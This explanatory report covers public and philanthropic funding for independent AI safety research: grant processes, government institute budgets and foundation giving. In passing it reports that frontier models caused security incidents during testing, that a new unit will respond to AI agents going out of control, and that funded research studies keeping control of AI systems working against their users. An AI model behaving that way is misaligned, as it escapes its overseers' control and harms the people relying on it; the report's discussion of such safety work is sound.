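# Public Funding for Independent AI Safety Research: Budgets, Eligibility and Independence from Industry

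## What is independent AI safety research, and how is it paid for?

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (making a system act as people intend), evaluation (testing what a system can do and how it behaves), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer) and robustness (keeping a system reliable when its inputs are unfamiliar or hostile). Frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) do much of this work themselves. Universities, non-profit organisations and government institutes also do safety research, funded by governments, foundations and frontier developers.

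The field took shape from the mid-2010s, according to Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). It developed alongside AI ethics, which deals with fairness, privacy and accountability and focuses mostly on harms that deployed systems have already caused. The boundary between the two fields is disputed, and some researchers work in both. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers at the venues it covered, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%, when safety overtook ethics.

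A university computer science group could, for example, take an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), train it further to find and patch software flaws, and measure whether it also gets better at exploiting them. Thinking Machines included a question of this kind in its list of promising directions in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). A psychology group could give half of its volunteers a flattering chatbot and the other half a blunt one, then compare the decisions they make. Neither project requires a new frontier model, but both require salaries, and the second also requires a few hundred volunteers. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and found that the main obstacles to studies with human subjects were time, funding and access to participants.

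### The move from universities to companies

Who pays for this work became a pressing question because universities no longer build the systems that most need study. Academic institutions produced about 65% of large-scale machine learning models in 2012 and 10% in 2023, according to an earlier count cited in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies alone produced 87 of them, companies and universities together produced five, and universities alone produced one. The two counts use different definitions, so they don't form a single trend. The research group Epoch AI also selected the 2025 models by hand rather than counting every release, but a different selection would be unlikely to give universities a large share.

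Universities still publish far more AI research than companies. They wrote 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, compared with 11.5% for companies, according to Stanford HAI figures that exclude authors of unknown affiliation. Universities also lead in research on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other applications are built. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) attributes 4,851 papers to 611 academic institutions and 1,425 to 163 companies, although Google and Microsoft each published more than any single university. Academics have kept publishing but have lost the means to build frontier systems.

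Researchers, as well as computing resources, have moved to industry. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) repeats an older estimate that 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. Joint work between academia and industry does not make up for this shift. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), which analyzed AI preprints from 2021 to early 2025, found that collaboration between academic and industrial researchers was suppressed even as the field grew.

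Developers control most of the resources needed to study frontier systems, and they have a commercial interest in what the studies find. In 2025 they released 80 of the 95 notable models without the training code. Stanford HAI notes that this makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results or check safety claims. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) cites evidence that corporate research favours work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, over problems like bias that appear once people use the model. Separate evidence addresses whether company funding also changes findings.

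### Academic, external and independent

Research is independent when no company with a stake in the result controls its questions, methods or publication. People often use "independent" interchangeably with "academic", which means the research takes place at a university, and "external", which means it takes place outside a frontier developer.

Suppose a professor tests whether a company's chatbot encourages users to make bad financial decisions. The company provides free access to the model, and in return the contract lets it approve the paper before publication. The study is academic and external, but it is not independent. It would be independent if the contract had no approval clause and the professor were free to choose the question and the method. If a two-person non-profit ran the same study on a foundation grant with no such clause, the research would be external and independent but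 not academic. A doctoral student who writes a thesis chapter while working inside the developer is doing academic research that is not external.

Amazon lists its research awards and its centres with the University of Southern California and MIT among its efforts to advance alignment research, in a passage of its safety framework reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Work at those centres can be both academic and external, but whether it is independent depends on who chooses the topics and who can hold back a paper, which the university affiliation alone does not show.

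This definition of independence depends on whether a company controls the research, not on who pays for it. A company can in principle fund independent research if it gives up control of it, and a researcher who takes no company money can still lose independence by accepting conditions on access to a model. The definition covers only companies, but governments can steer research too. Chesterman and Loy note that research funding has recently been used as a weapon to enforce ideological compliance at universities in the United States.

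### Four sources of money

Governments pay for this research through research councils, such as UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) or the US National Science Foundation, and through AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced systems and study their risks. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute. Some governments also provide computing time on public machines.

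Foundations spend private wealth for a charitable purpose and can set their own priorities. Astralis Foundation offers around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make advanced AI safe. Its funding call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, closes on 23 October 2026, and most grants are expected to be between $100,000 and $2 million. The call is mainly about policy, which shows that a foundation's AI safety money need not go to laboratories.

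Companies give cash, free use of their products, or both. Thinking Machines, for example, offers safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its model-training service.

Pooled funds combine money from several funders in one programme. A large example is the Alignment Project, led by the AI Security Institute. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists its backers, which include British, Canadian and Australian government bodies, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, and the companies Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. A pooled fund can put a public body between a company and the researcher, though how much this separates them depends on the fund's rules.

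Funding statistics do not always use these categories. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) examined the funding acknowledgements of 104,226 scientific papers that cite AI foundation models. It found that public money alone funded 36.8% of the papers, a mix of public and private money funded 12.2%, and private money alone funded 2.6%. It identified no funder for the remaining 48.3%. Its "private" category combines companies with foundations, so the figures do not isolate company money. The papers also cover all of science, not just safety research.

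### One grant from call to publication

The Alignment Project's first round shows how a grant works and where a funder can influence it. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* opened the call on 30 July 2025, with a deadline six weeks later. The funder's influence begins before anyone applies, because the call lists the problems the funder wants solved. The two priority questions were how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Applicants could propose other topics relevant to AI safety, but they had good reason to reshape their questions to fit the priorities.

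To be eligible, applicants had to belong to a university, non-profit or company and pass financial and legal checks. The lead applicant also needed an employment contract with the host organisation. Rules like these exclude some people before anyone reads their proposals.

Applicants then submitted a short expression of interest, including a problem statement of at most 500 words. Research Sponsors, experts the institute assigns to proposals, judged the submissions on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity. Actionability included how the research "aligns with industry or regulatory needs". A government can reasonably want this, but the criterion could count against a study whose main result is that an industry practice does not work.

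Sponsors, who work with the funder, spent three or four weeks helping shortlisted applicants revise their proposals. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describes this help as covering scope, methods and budget. New applicants may find it very useful, but it also lets sponsors reshape a study before the final review. To guard against this, the institute kept sponsors off the final panel, which made recommendations to a selection board.

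The guidance also allowed each member of the coalition, which already included AWS and Anthropic, to "review and score applications according to their own criteria". When OpenAI joined in February 2026, it said its money would not "influence the existing process", according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The promise is compatible with the guidance but weaker than it sounds, because the process as written already let funders apply their own criteria.

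Successful applicants receive a funding agreement, which the AI Security Institute describes as typically not negotiable. Researchers own what they invent, and the project receives a free worldwide licence to use it. The agreement is with the university or other host, so a researcher who changes university mid-project loses the grant.

Payment terms also give the funder some control over the work. The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears, on condition that the recipient reports progress against milestones, and it may end the funding or ask for part of it back if a project fails without good reason. The AI Security Institute has a stricter rule for another of its programmes, the *AISI Challenge Fund*, which normally pays at the end of the project, after the institute has approved the final report. This is presumably meant to protect public money, but it also lets the institute withhold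 payment and leaves the host to cover the costs in the meantime.

Publication is the last point at which a funder can influence research, and probably the most important for independence. The AI Security Institute told applicants to the Alignment Project that it would decide any publication restrictions case by case, depending on the source of the money and the type of project, and that they should clarify the requirements with the funder before releasing results. This policy does not guarantee in advance that a researcher can publish an unwelcome finding, though it might never block a paper. An applicant who cares about this would do well to get the answer in writing before signing.

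### Why headline sums mislead

The same fund shows how hard it is to establish what a funder has spent. It was worth £15 million at launch. In February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that over £27 million was "available", including £5.6 million, about a fifth, from OpenAI. The same day, the department announced awards to 60 projects in eight countries and a second round for the summer. According to the Alignment Project's website, over £27 million has already been "awarded" in the first round, to over 60 projects.

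It is unclear whether the first round awarded all of the £27 million available. If it did, the second round needs new funds. If the money was meant for both rounds, the first awards came to less. Sixty grants from £27 million would average £450,000, within the fund's usual range of £50,000 to £1 million, so the website's version is plausible, but only a list of grants with their amounts could confirm it. Astralis's $10 million is at an earlier stage, since the foundation only "expects" to allocate it.

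The Alignment Project recommends that projects last between six and 24 months. A grant of £1 million over two years is £500,000 a year, which is the figure to compare with a company's annual spending. Totals covering several years of a programme look large next to budgets for a single year.

Cash and in-kind support (computing time, access to models or help from staff) are also hard to add together. An Alignment Project package can contain money for salaries, computing credits and expert advice. For-profit applicants may instead receive venture capital, which is an investment in exchange for a share of the company rather than a grant. Credits cannot pay a postdoctoral researcher. Their face value is the seller's price, which may be well above the seller's cost, and they may tie a project to the seller's products. Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that papers acknowledging industry cloud credits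 made less use of open-weight models, though they treat this as an association, not proof that the credits caused it.

Funding comparisons are most distorted when they mix external grants, which go to researchers outside the funder's organisation, with in-house budgets, which pay for the funder's own staff, computers and running costs. A government institute can have a large budget and give little of it away. Chesterman and Loy compare the $1.5 billion that the US government allocated to non-defence academic AI research in 2021 with a similar sum that Google spent on DeepMind alone. The comparison is five years old and shows a striking gap between universities and industry, but it sets grants to a whole country's academics against one company's in-house budget. Both sums also cover AI in general, so they do not show how much went to safety.

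Currency conversion adds a smaller error. OpenAI's contribution is reported as both $7.5 million and £5.6 million. At that exchange rate, £27 million would be about $36 million, but Business Today reports $34 million. This matters much less than treating a multi-year announcement, partly in credits, as one year's cash grants, which can make a total several times too large.

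## How much do governments spend on it?

The clearest figures for public spending on this research are the budgets of AI safety institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had £66 million for the financial year 2025/26, according to the science department that runs it (DSIT, 2025). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had about $15 million for fiscal year 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. At the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project, AISI's budget was about $88 million, almost six times CAISI's.

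Grants are harder to add up because much of the relevant work is funded from general budgets for science, defence and technical standards, which rarely list safety separately. Ministers also tend to announce a total without saying how many years it covers, so some of the largest sums have no reliable yearly figure.

### The United Kingdom

In 2023 the British government provided £100 million to start a taskforce on frontier AI models, which became the AI Safety Institute later that year and was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The £100 million was not an annual budget, so we can't tell from it whether spending rose or fell before 2025/26.

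DSIT set aside £60 million a year for AISI from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in all. Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, an account of the multi-year budgets that the Treasury set in June 2025, also gives a figure of £240 million. This appears to be the same money, so adding the two would count it twice. The yearly sum is 9% lower than in 2025/26, although DSIT describes the allocation as enough "to maintain current operations". If inflation runs at 2%, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what about £57 million buys in 2026/27. These figures are plans, and DSIT warns that it may move money between years and programmes and that its final spending may differ.

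In October 2026, the government promised AISI an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that concern had grown after OpenAI and Anthropic models caused security incidents during testing. The Chancellor repeated the promise in the Budget, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

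HM Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million for AISI covers, although in the same announcement it spread £23 million for the AI Economics Institute over three years. If AISI's money covers the three financial years from 2027/28, it would add £40 million a year and bring the institute's annual funding to £100 million. Over five years it would add £24 million a year, which would still be a large increase.

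The package's headline total overstates spending on safety research. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) counts more than £415 million for "AI security", of which AISI receives 29%. The rest is £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that finds weaknesses in the country's computer systems, and £60 million for a national cyber defence programme. These projects mostly use AI to protect people from disease or hacking. They may produce useful safety findings, but their purpose isn't to study whether AI systems themselves are safe. The new biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, on top of £100 million in public cash.

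The Budget also included a smaller but more relevant item, £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit. The unit will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) go out of control. This is emergency response more than research, though the incident records could be valuable to researchers if the unit shares them.

Most of AISI's own budget probably counts as safety research, because the institute's main job is testing models. Some of it does not, because AISI also briefs policymakers in Britain and allied countries. DSIT's single budget line does not separate the briefings from the laboratory work.

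AISI has run three grant programmes for outsiders. The Systemic Safety Grants, which the government announced in 2024 at £8.5 million, paid for studies of how AI affects systems that people depend on, such as infrastructure and public services. The Challenge Fund is worth £5 million and gives up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The fund covers the misuse of AI and the protection of critical systems from failure. The third and largest programme is the Alignment Project.

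A different public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), runs the biggest British programme of external grants. ARIA funds ambitious and risky science, and has backed the programme, Safeguarded AI, with £59 million. Safeguarded AI aims to replace some of the testing of AI systems with mathematical proof. Suppose an AI system controls the valves in a water treatment plant. Researchers first write a "world model", a mathematical description of how the water responds to each action. They then write a specification, such as a limit on the probability that chlorine exceeds a safe level. The last piece is a proof certificate, which shows that the controller meets the specification in the world model and which a computer can check quickly. If the model leaves out something important, such as a leaking pipe, the proof is still valid, but the controller may not meet the specification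 in the real plant.

ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams at Oxford, Edinburgh, York, Bristol and other British universities, groups in Pisa and Tallinn, small non-profits, and two researchers with no institution, whom many public funders would turn away. Nearly all of the programme's theoretical work is clearly safety research. Its applied work is harder to classify. ARIA now describes the goal as using "fleets of AI agents" to model and verify critical systems, and its open call is for cybersecurity. Such projects may use AI to make ordinary software safer, rather than make AI itself safer.

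ARIA gives the £59 million as a total for the programme, so it can't be converted to a yearly figure. The agency's whole budget is due to rise from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30, but DSIT has not reserved any of that growth for AI safety.

The government also gave £60 million in June 2026 to two university laboratories, BOLD, led by Oxford, and SOFAIR, led by University College London. There is little reason to count this external grant as safety funding, although it is as large as a year of AISI's planned budget and including it would change the British total a great deal. *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) presents the grant as a way for Britain to do AI research without matching the cash and computing power of the large technology companies, which is a goal for AI research in general. Some of the laboratories' work may turn out to be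 relevant to safety, but that possibility does not justify adding the £60 million to a safety total.

### The United States

CAISI's budget is given as either $10 million or $15 million, depending on whether part of a federal loan is counted. Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026. CAISI also had a $10 million loan to use across fiscal years 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. Adding half of the loan to the appropriation gives $15 million.

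The lower figure is a better guide to long-term funding, because CAISI's appropriation was also $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre's regular funding therefore stayed flat while the models it tests improved rapidly. The Institute for Progress puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that price, $15 million pays for about 43 people and $10 million for fewer than 30, with nothing left for computing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that CAISI struggles to recruit because its experts could easily earn more in the private sector.

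The loan covered a period that ended in September 2026. Unless CAISI has some of it left or Congress provides more, the centre's budget will fall by a third as demand for its work grows. The president's request for fiscal year 2027 would raise the budget to $27 million, with an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models, and assessments of AI progress in the United States and abroad. A House bill would set CAISI's funding at $20 million a year. Agencies are working under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026, and final spending levels remain unsettled, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

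Some of CAISI's work is safety research, such as measuring whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Its comparisons of American and Chinese models also serve trade and security policy. The same staff and tests are used for both purposes, so any split of the $15 million between safety and policy would be artificial.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST had $55 million for AI research in fiscal year 2026, including CAISI's $10 million, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. Some of the other $45 million will fund work on reliability and risk, but the share is unknown, and counting the full $55 million as safety spending would overstate the total.

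NIST's leaders might be able to move more money to CAISI themselves, because the Institute for Progress estimates that about 70% of the agency's $1.1 billion account for laboratory research is flexible. But the 2026 spending deal stops agencies from cutting a programme's funding by more than 5% without permission from Congress, and the words "up to" in CAISI's appropriation may cap its funding.

NIST may also have less money to move. *House panel reins in Trump's proposed cuts to science funding* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reported that the president asked for $854 million for NIST in 2027, compared with a current budget of $1.85 billion. About $662 million of the current budget is earmarked for projects that individual members of Congress sponsor. Excluding earmarks, the proposed cut is about 28%, which is still deep for an agency that provides much of CAISI's expertise.

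The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave safety research a prominent place but no budget. It recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a programme on interpretability, robustness and the control of AI systems, together with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF). The Institute for Progress notes that the plan only sets out what agencies "should" do and is not binding. The think tank also judged that, with $26 million a year, CAISI would be too small to collaborate with DARPA. CAISI had little more than half of that in 2026, so its role in the programme looks doubtful for now. DARPA has funded outside teams to study how attackers can deceive AI systems, but this work is mainly about military reliability and does not provide a clear yearly total for safety spending.

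### Cuts and delays at the National Science Foundation

The NSF matters more than CAISI to most American academics because it mainly awards external grants. It planned to award $20 million over two years through Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, its only programme specifically for AI safety. Other safety projects compete for grants with the rest of computer science, so their funding can fall when the NSF's general budget shrinks.

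On paper, the agency's budget fell only slightly in 2026. The White House asked Congress to cut it by 57%, but Congress gave the agency $8.8 billion, down from $9.1 billion the year before, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. The American Association for the Advancement of Science calculated that the bills would leave total federal research funding 3.6% below its 2025 level, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Senate advances bills rejecting Trump’s efforts to slash research funding*.

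An appropriation only helps a laboratory when the agency sends out the money. Lawmakers questioned Kratsios in 2026 about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the administration had held up, and he said he did not know the details, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). If the figure is right, the delayed grants total more than three times the $300 million that Congress cut. A delay is less final than a cut, but it can do similar harm to a small research group. A professor who cannot promise a salary for September may have to turn away a doctoral student in April, even if the grant arrives in December.

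How much of this fell on AI safety is unknown, because the $1 billion covers every field the NSF supports. The case that cuts hurt AI research in general is plausible but rests mostly on history. University of Chicago professors Rebecca Willett and Henry Hoffmann argue in *Federal budget cuts threaten to decimate America's AI superiority* (UChicago Data Science Institute) that today's commercial systems grew out of NSF-funded university work on deep learning and language. They put all federal spending on AI research at "well under $4 billion" a year. Their essay warns about what the cuts could do but does not measure their effects so far, and both professors work in fields that depend on federal grants. Their argument may well apply more strongly to safety than to AI in general, because companies have a stronger commercial reason to replace lost public funding for research that improves their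 products than for research on what those products do wrong.

New AI funding is unlikely to fill the gap. The White House has pledged $5 billion for AI in science, but the money will come from the existing budgets of the NSF, NASA and other agencies. It will support the use of AI to make discoveries in other fields. A machine learning group could qualify by building a model for chemists, so the funding may pull researchers away from safety.

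The administration has also proposed a rule that would let political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, choose which proposals receive federal grants. Kratsios said that awards would remain merit-based and that the current system funds too few unconventional ideas. Thousands of scientists have opposed the change. Under the rule, an AI safety project on a politically unwelcome subject could lose its funding without a scientific reason, even if no company had any part in the decision.

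For 2027, the president requested $4 billion for the NSF, a cut of 54%, and a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion, a cut of 20%. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* backs AI research at both the NSF and NIST. Given last year's result, the 54% cut seems unlikely, but even the House subcommittee's cut would be much larger than the 2026 cut.

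### Other governments

Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million over five years for a Canadian AI Safety Institute, or C$10 million a year. CIFAR, a Canadian research charity, runs a programme that gives part of this money to university researchers. Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 provided A$29.9 million for an Australian institute. Both countries also fund researchers through the Alignment Project.

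The European Union mostly funds AI safety work through contracts or as part of broader programmes. In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, invited bids for €9.08 million of contracts for technical help on AI safety. The office sets the questions, so contractors have less freedom than researchers with grants. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, supports work on reliable and trustworthy AI alongside industrial and social goals, so it is difficult to work out how much it spends on safety. British researchers can also compete for Horizon Europe funding. DSIT expects to pay £2.1 billion towards EU programmes in 2026/27, which also covers the Copernicus satellites.

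Asian governments have tended to build their AI safety institutes on existing organisations. Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which it had founded in 2022 with S$50 million, its AI safety institute. The centre also studies privacy and other digital trust topics, so only part of that sum is for AI safety. Japan placed its institute inside a public information technology agency, and South Korea put its institute in a national electronics laboratory. China's counterpart is a network of existing universities and research bodies. In Japan, South Korea and China, the host organisations cover much of the cost of staff and equipment, so a budget for the institute alone would understate what the government spends.

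### The programmes side by side

| Country | Programme | Sum | Period | Per year | External grant or in-house budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute | £66m | 2025/26 | £66m | Mostly in-house |
| UK | AI Security Institute, planned | £240m | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60m | Mostly in-house |
| UK | AI Security Institute, 2026 Budget | £120m extra | Not stated | Unknown | Split not stated |
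| UK | Systemic Safety Grants | £8.5m | Announced 2024 | Unknown | External |
| UK | Challenge Fund | £5m | Launched 2025 | Unknown | External |
| UK and partners | Alignment Project | Over £27m | From 2025 | Unknown | External, partly private money |
| UK | ARIA Safeguarded AI | £59m | Not stated | Unknown | External |
| UK | Oxford and UCL laboratories | £60m | Announced 2026 | Unknown | External, general AI research |
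| US | CAISI | $15m, including half of a loan | Fiscal year 2026 | $15m | Mostly in-house |
| US | Other AI research at NIST | $45m | Fiscal year 2026 | $45m | Mostly in-house, safety share unknown |
| US | NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20m planned | Two years from 2023 | $10m | External, partly private money |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m | Five years from 2024/25 | C$10m | Both |
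| EU | AI Office safety contracts | €9.08m | Tendered 2025 | Unknown | External contracts |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | A$29.9m | Announced 2025 | Unknown | Split unknown |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | S$50m | From 2022 | Unknown | University centre, wider than AI safety |

The rows cannot be summed to give a world total. The AI Security Institute's grants come at least partly out of its own budget, so including both would count some money twice. The table also leaves out ordinary research council grants. UK Research and Innovation had £8.8 billion for all subjects in 2025/26, and some of that will have gone to AI safety projects under other names.

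### How much reaches outside researchers?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) probably spends between a tenth and a quarter of its budget on grants. It reports more than £15 million in grant funding but doesn't say over what period. That would be about 23% of its budget if it all came from 2025/26, or about 11% if it were spread over two years at that level of funding. The share could be lower still, because the £15 million may include contributions from the institute's partners in the Alignment Project, or somewhat higher, because £15 million is a minimum.

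Including ARIA raises the share of British government safety funding that goes to outside researchers. If ARIA spends its £59 million evenly over four years and AISI's £15 million covers two, outside researchers would receive about £22 million a year out of a combined £81 million, or a little over a quarter. Both periods are guesses, and a longer ARIA programme would lower the figure. Even so, external funding depends heavily on one ARIA programme with one technical approach, mathematical verification, which offers little to a researcher who wants to study, for example, how chatbots affect teenagers.

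A comparable estimate isn't possible for the United States, because the NSF's safety projects are scattered across its general grants. CAISI is unlikely to become a major source of grants even if it grows. The Institute for Progress has drawn up an $84 million budget for it, but only about 8% would go to contracts and grants combined, and much of that would pay for specialist services for CAISI's own projects.

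Current plans in both countries favour in-house work. The American budget request for 2027 would nearly double CAISI's funding and cut that of the NSF, the main public funder of university computer science, by more than half. In Britain, HM Treasury described the extra £120 million as money for AISI's testing, research and technical standards, and did not mention grants. AISI may still pass some of the money on to outside researchers. If it doesn't, British spending on AI safety will rise sharply but a smaller share will reach them.

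## How much do foundations and AI companies give?

Private donors funded AI safety research years before governments set up institutes for it. In 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit in Boston, for research on keeping AI beneficial, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. Almost 300 teams applied, and the institute chose 37 to share about $7 million over three years, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015).

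The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, has a larger figure in its title. The $11 million appears to be Musk's gift plus $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The 37 teams were due to receive less than two-thirds of that total, because the round was only the first stage of Musk's programme.

The grants varied greatly in size. A centre at Oxford and another at Cambridge shared £1 million, according to Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). This was probably the largest award, which Engadget reported as about $1.5 million. AI Impacts, a small research project, received $49,310. Grace wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015) that this and a smaller grant would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. The whole round came to about $2.3 million a year.

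### The largest foundations

Coefficient Giving is now by far the largest private funder of AI safety work. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, provide most of its money. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about 50 times the whole 2015 round.

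Coefficient's 2025 commitments were about 12 times the roughly £22 million that British government programmes may give outside researchers each year.

The comparison somewhat overstates Coefficient's giving, because a commitment can cover several years. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI will get $68 million over three years. Coefficient's totals also include computer security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people for the field). The amount that goes to research in any one year is therefore well below the total.

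Most other funders are much smaller. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, estimates what each gives, often as a best guess from public information. The table uses Coefficient's own totals and the bulletin's estimates for the rest. The averages are calculated by simple division.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Grants in 2025 | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
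| Coefficient Giving | $351m | Over $1bn | 226 | About $1.8m on average |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | Unknown | Unknown |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | 89 | About $390,000 on average |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Unknown | Unknown |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | 27 | About $370,000 on average |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $10m a year | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
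| Manifund | $6m | $6m | 234 | About $26,000 on average |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $3m a year | Unknown | Unknown | $5,000 to $200,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | 0 | Unknown |

Coefficient's average of $1.8 million is based on the bulletin's 2025 total of $400 million, the sum of public grants from two of Coefficient's funds. That total is higher than Coefficient's own figure, possibly because one of the funds covers global catastrophic risks in general. A few very large grants also raise the average, so a typical recipient probably gets much less.

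The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and expects to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, mainly supports academics. The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants to individuals and new projects, but it has not published a payout report for a long time and warns of delays.

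The figure for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools several donors' money for urgent projects, is especially uncertain because the fund has raised $30 million over three years but hasn't reported how much it has spent. The forecast for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, is twice its giving in the first half of 2026.

### How concentrated is the money?

Coefficient provided about 70% of the roughly $500 million in the 2025 column. If the forecasts for 2026 are right, its share will fall to a little over half, because giving by Longview and the OpenAI Foundation is growing even faster. These shares are approximate, since some funders give through one another and the bulletin counts that money twice.

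An organisation with several funders can still get most of its money from one. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, reported more than $30 million of commitments in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), and named Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters. Longterm Wiki's copy of Coefficient's grant record lists a three-year grant of $28.7 million to FAR.AI in September 2025. If the total includes that grant, as seems likely, Coefficient is providing most of the money.

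A dominant funder can move quickly. Coefficient approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, 12 days after the first conversation, to start an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. But this arrangement also gives a few people a great deal of influence over the field, and a large project they turn down has few other potential funders.

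Staff time also limits how much Coefficient can give, so more donations would not immediately lead to more research. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post written from inside Coefficient, hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. The post is partly an appeal for job applicants, which is a reason to stress the shortage, but Coefficient's leadership also names staff time as its main constraint.

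### The $160 million grant to Resolution

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far went to Resolution, a non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160M commitment* (2026) reported the grant in July, a month after Resolution was established. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the $160 million into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well the non-profit recruits and how much computing it needs. The base is the safer figure to quote, but it includes a small budget for grants to other groups, so adding those groups' income to the total would count that money twice.

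Resolution plans to use AI systems to speed up theoretical work on alignment and to test the results on small and medium-sized models. For example, a researcher might ask a model to attempt hundreds of proofs about when a training method produces honest answers, check the promising ones, and then test whether the theory holds in a real system.

The government-led Alignment Project totals £27 million, which is less than a quarter of the Resolution grant and less than the conditional $52 million alone. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after first talking to Resolution, about as long as the Alignment Project gave applicants to submit their initial proposals.

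Resolution argues that this scale is necessary because AI developers are moving fast, with large teams and plenty of computing power. It expects good work to continue in universities and small non-profits, but doubts that they can match the developers' speed. This argument is reasonable for research that needs many people and machines working closely together, but weaker for work that one professor and two students can do. At the Alignment Project's average of £450,000, $160 million would pay for more than 260 grants, and that many teams would be less likely to share the same mistaken assumption.

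Coefficient can fund both approaches, since the Resolution grant is at most 16% of what it expects to commit in 2026. But Coefficient is Resolution's only funder, so the non-profit's future depends on Coefficient's decisions until it raises money elsewhere.

### Universities and non-profits

The biggest grants go to non-profits. Resolution, Redwood and Epoch will together receive about $300 million from Coefficient. Schmidt Sciences, the funder in the table most clearly aimed at academics, expects to give $20 million in 2026, about 2% of what Coefficient expects to commit. Some of Coefficient's money reaches universities, but its published totals don't separate them from non-profits.

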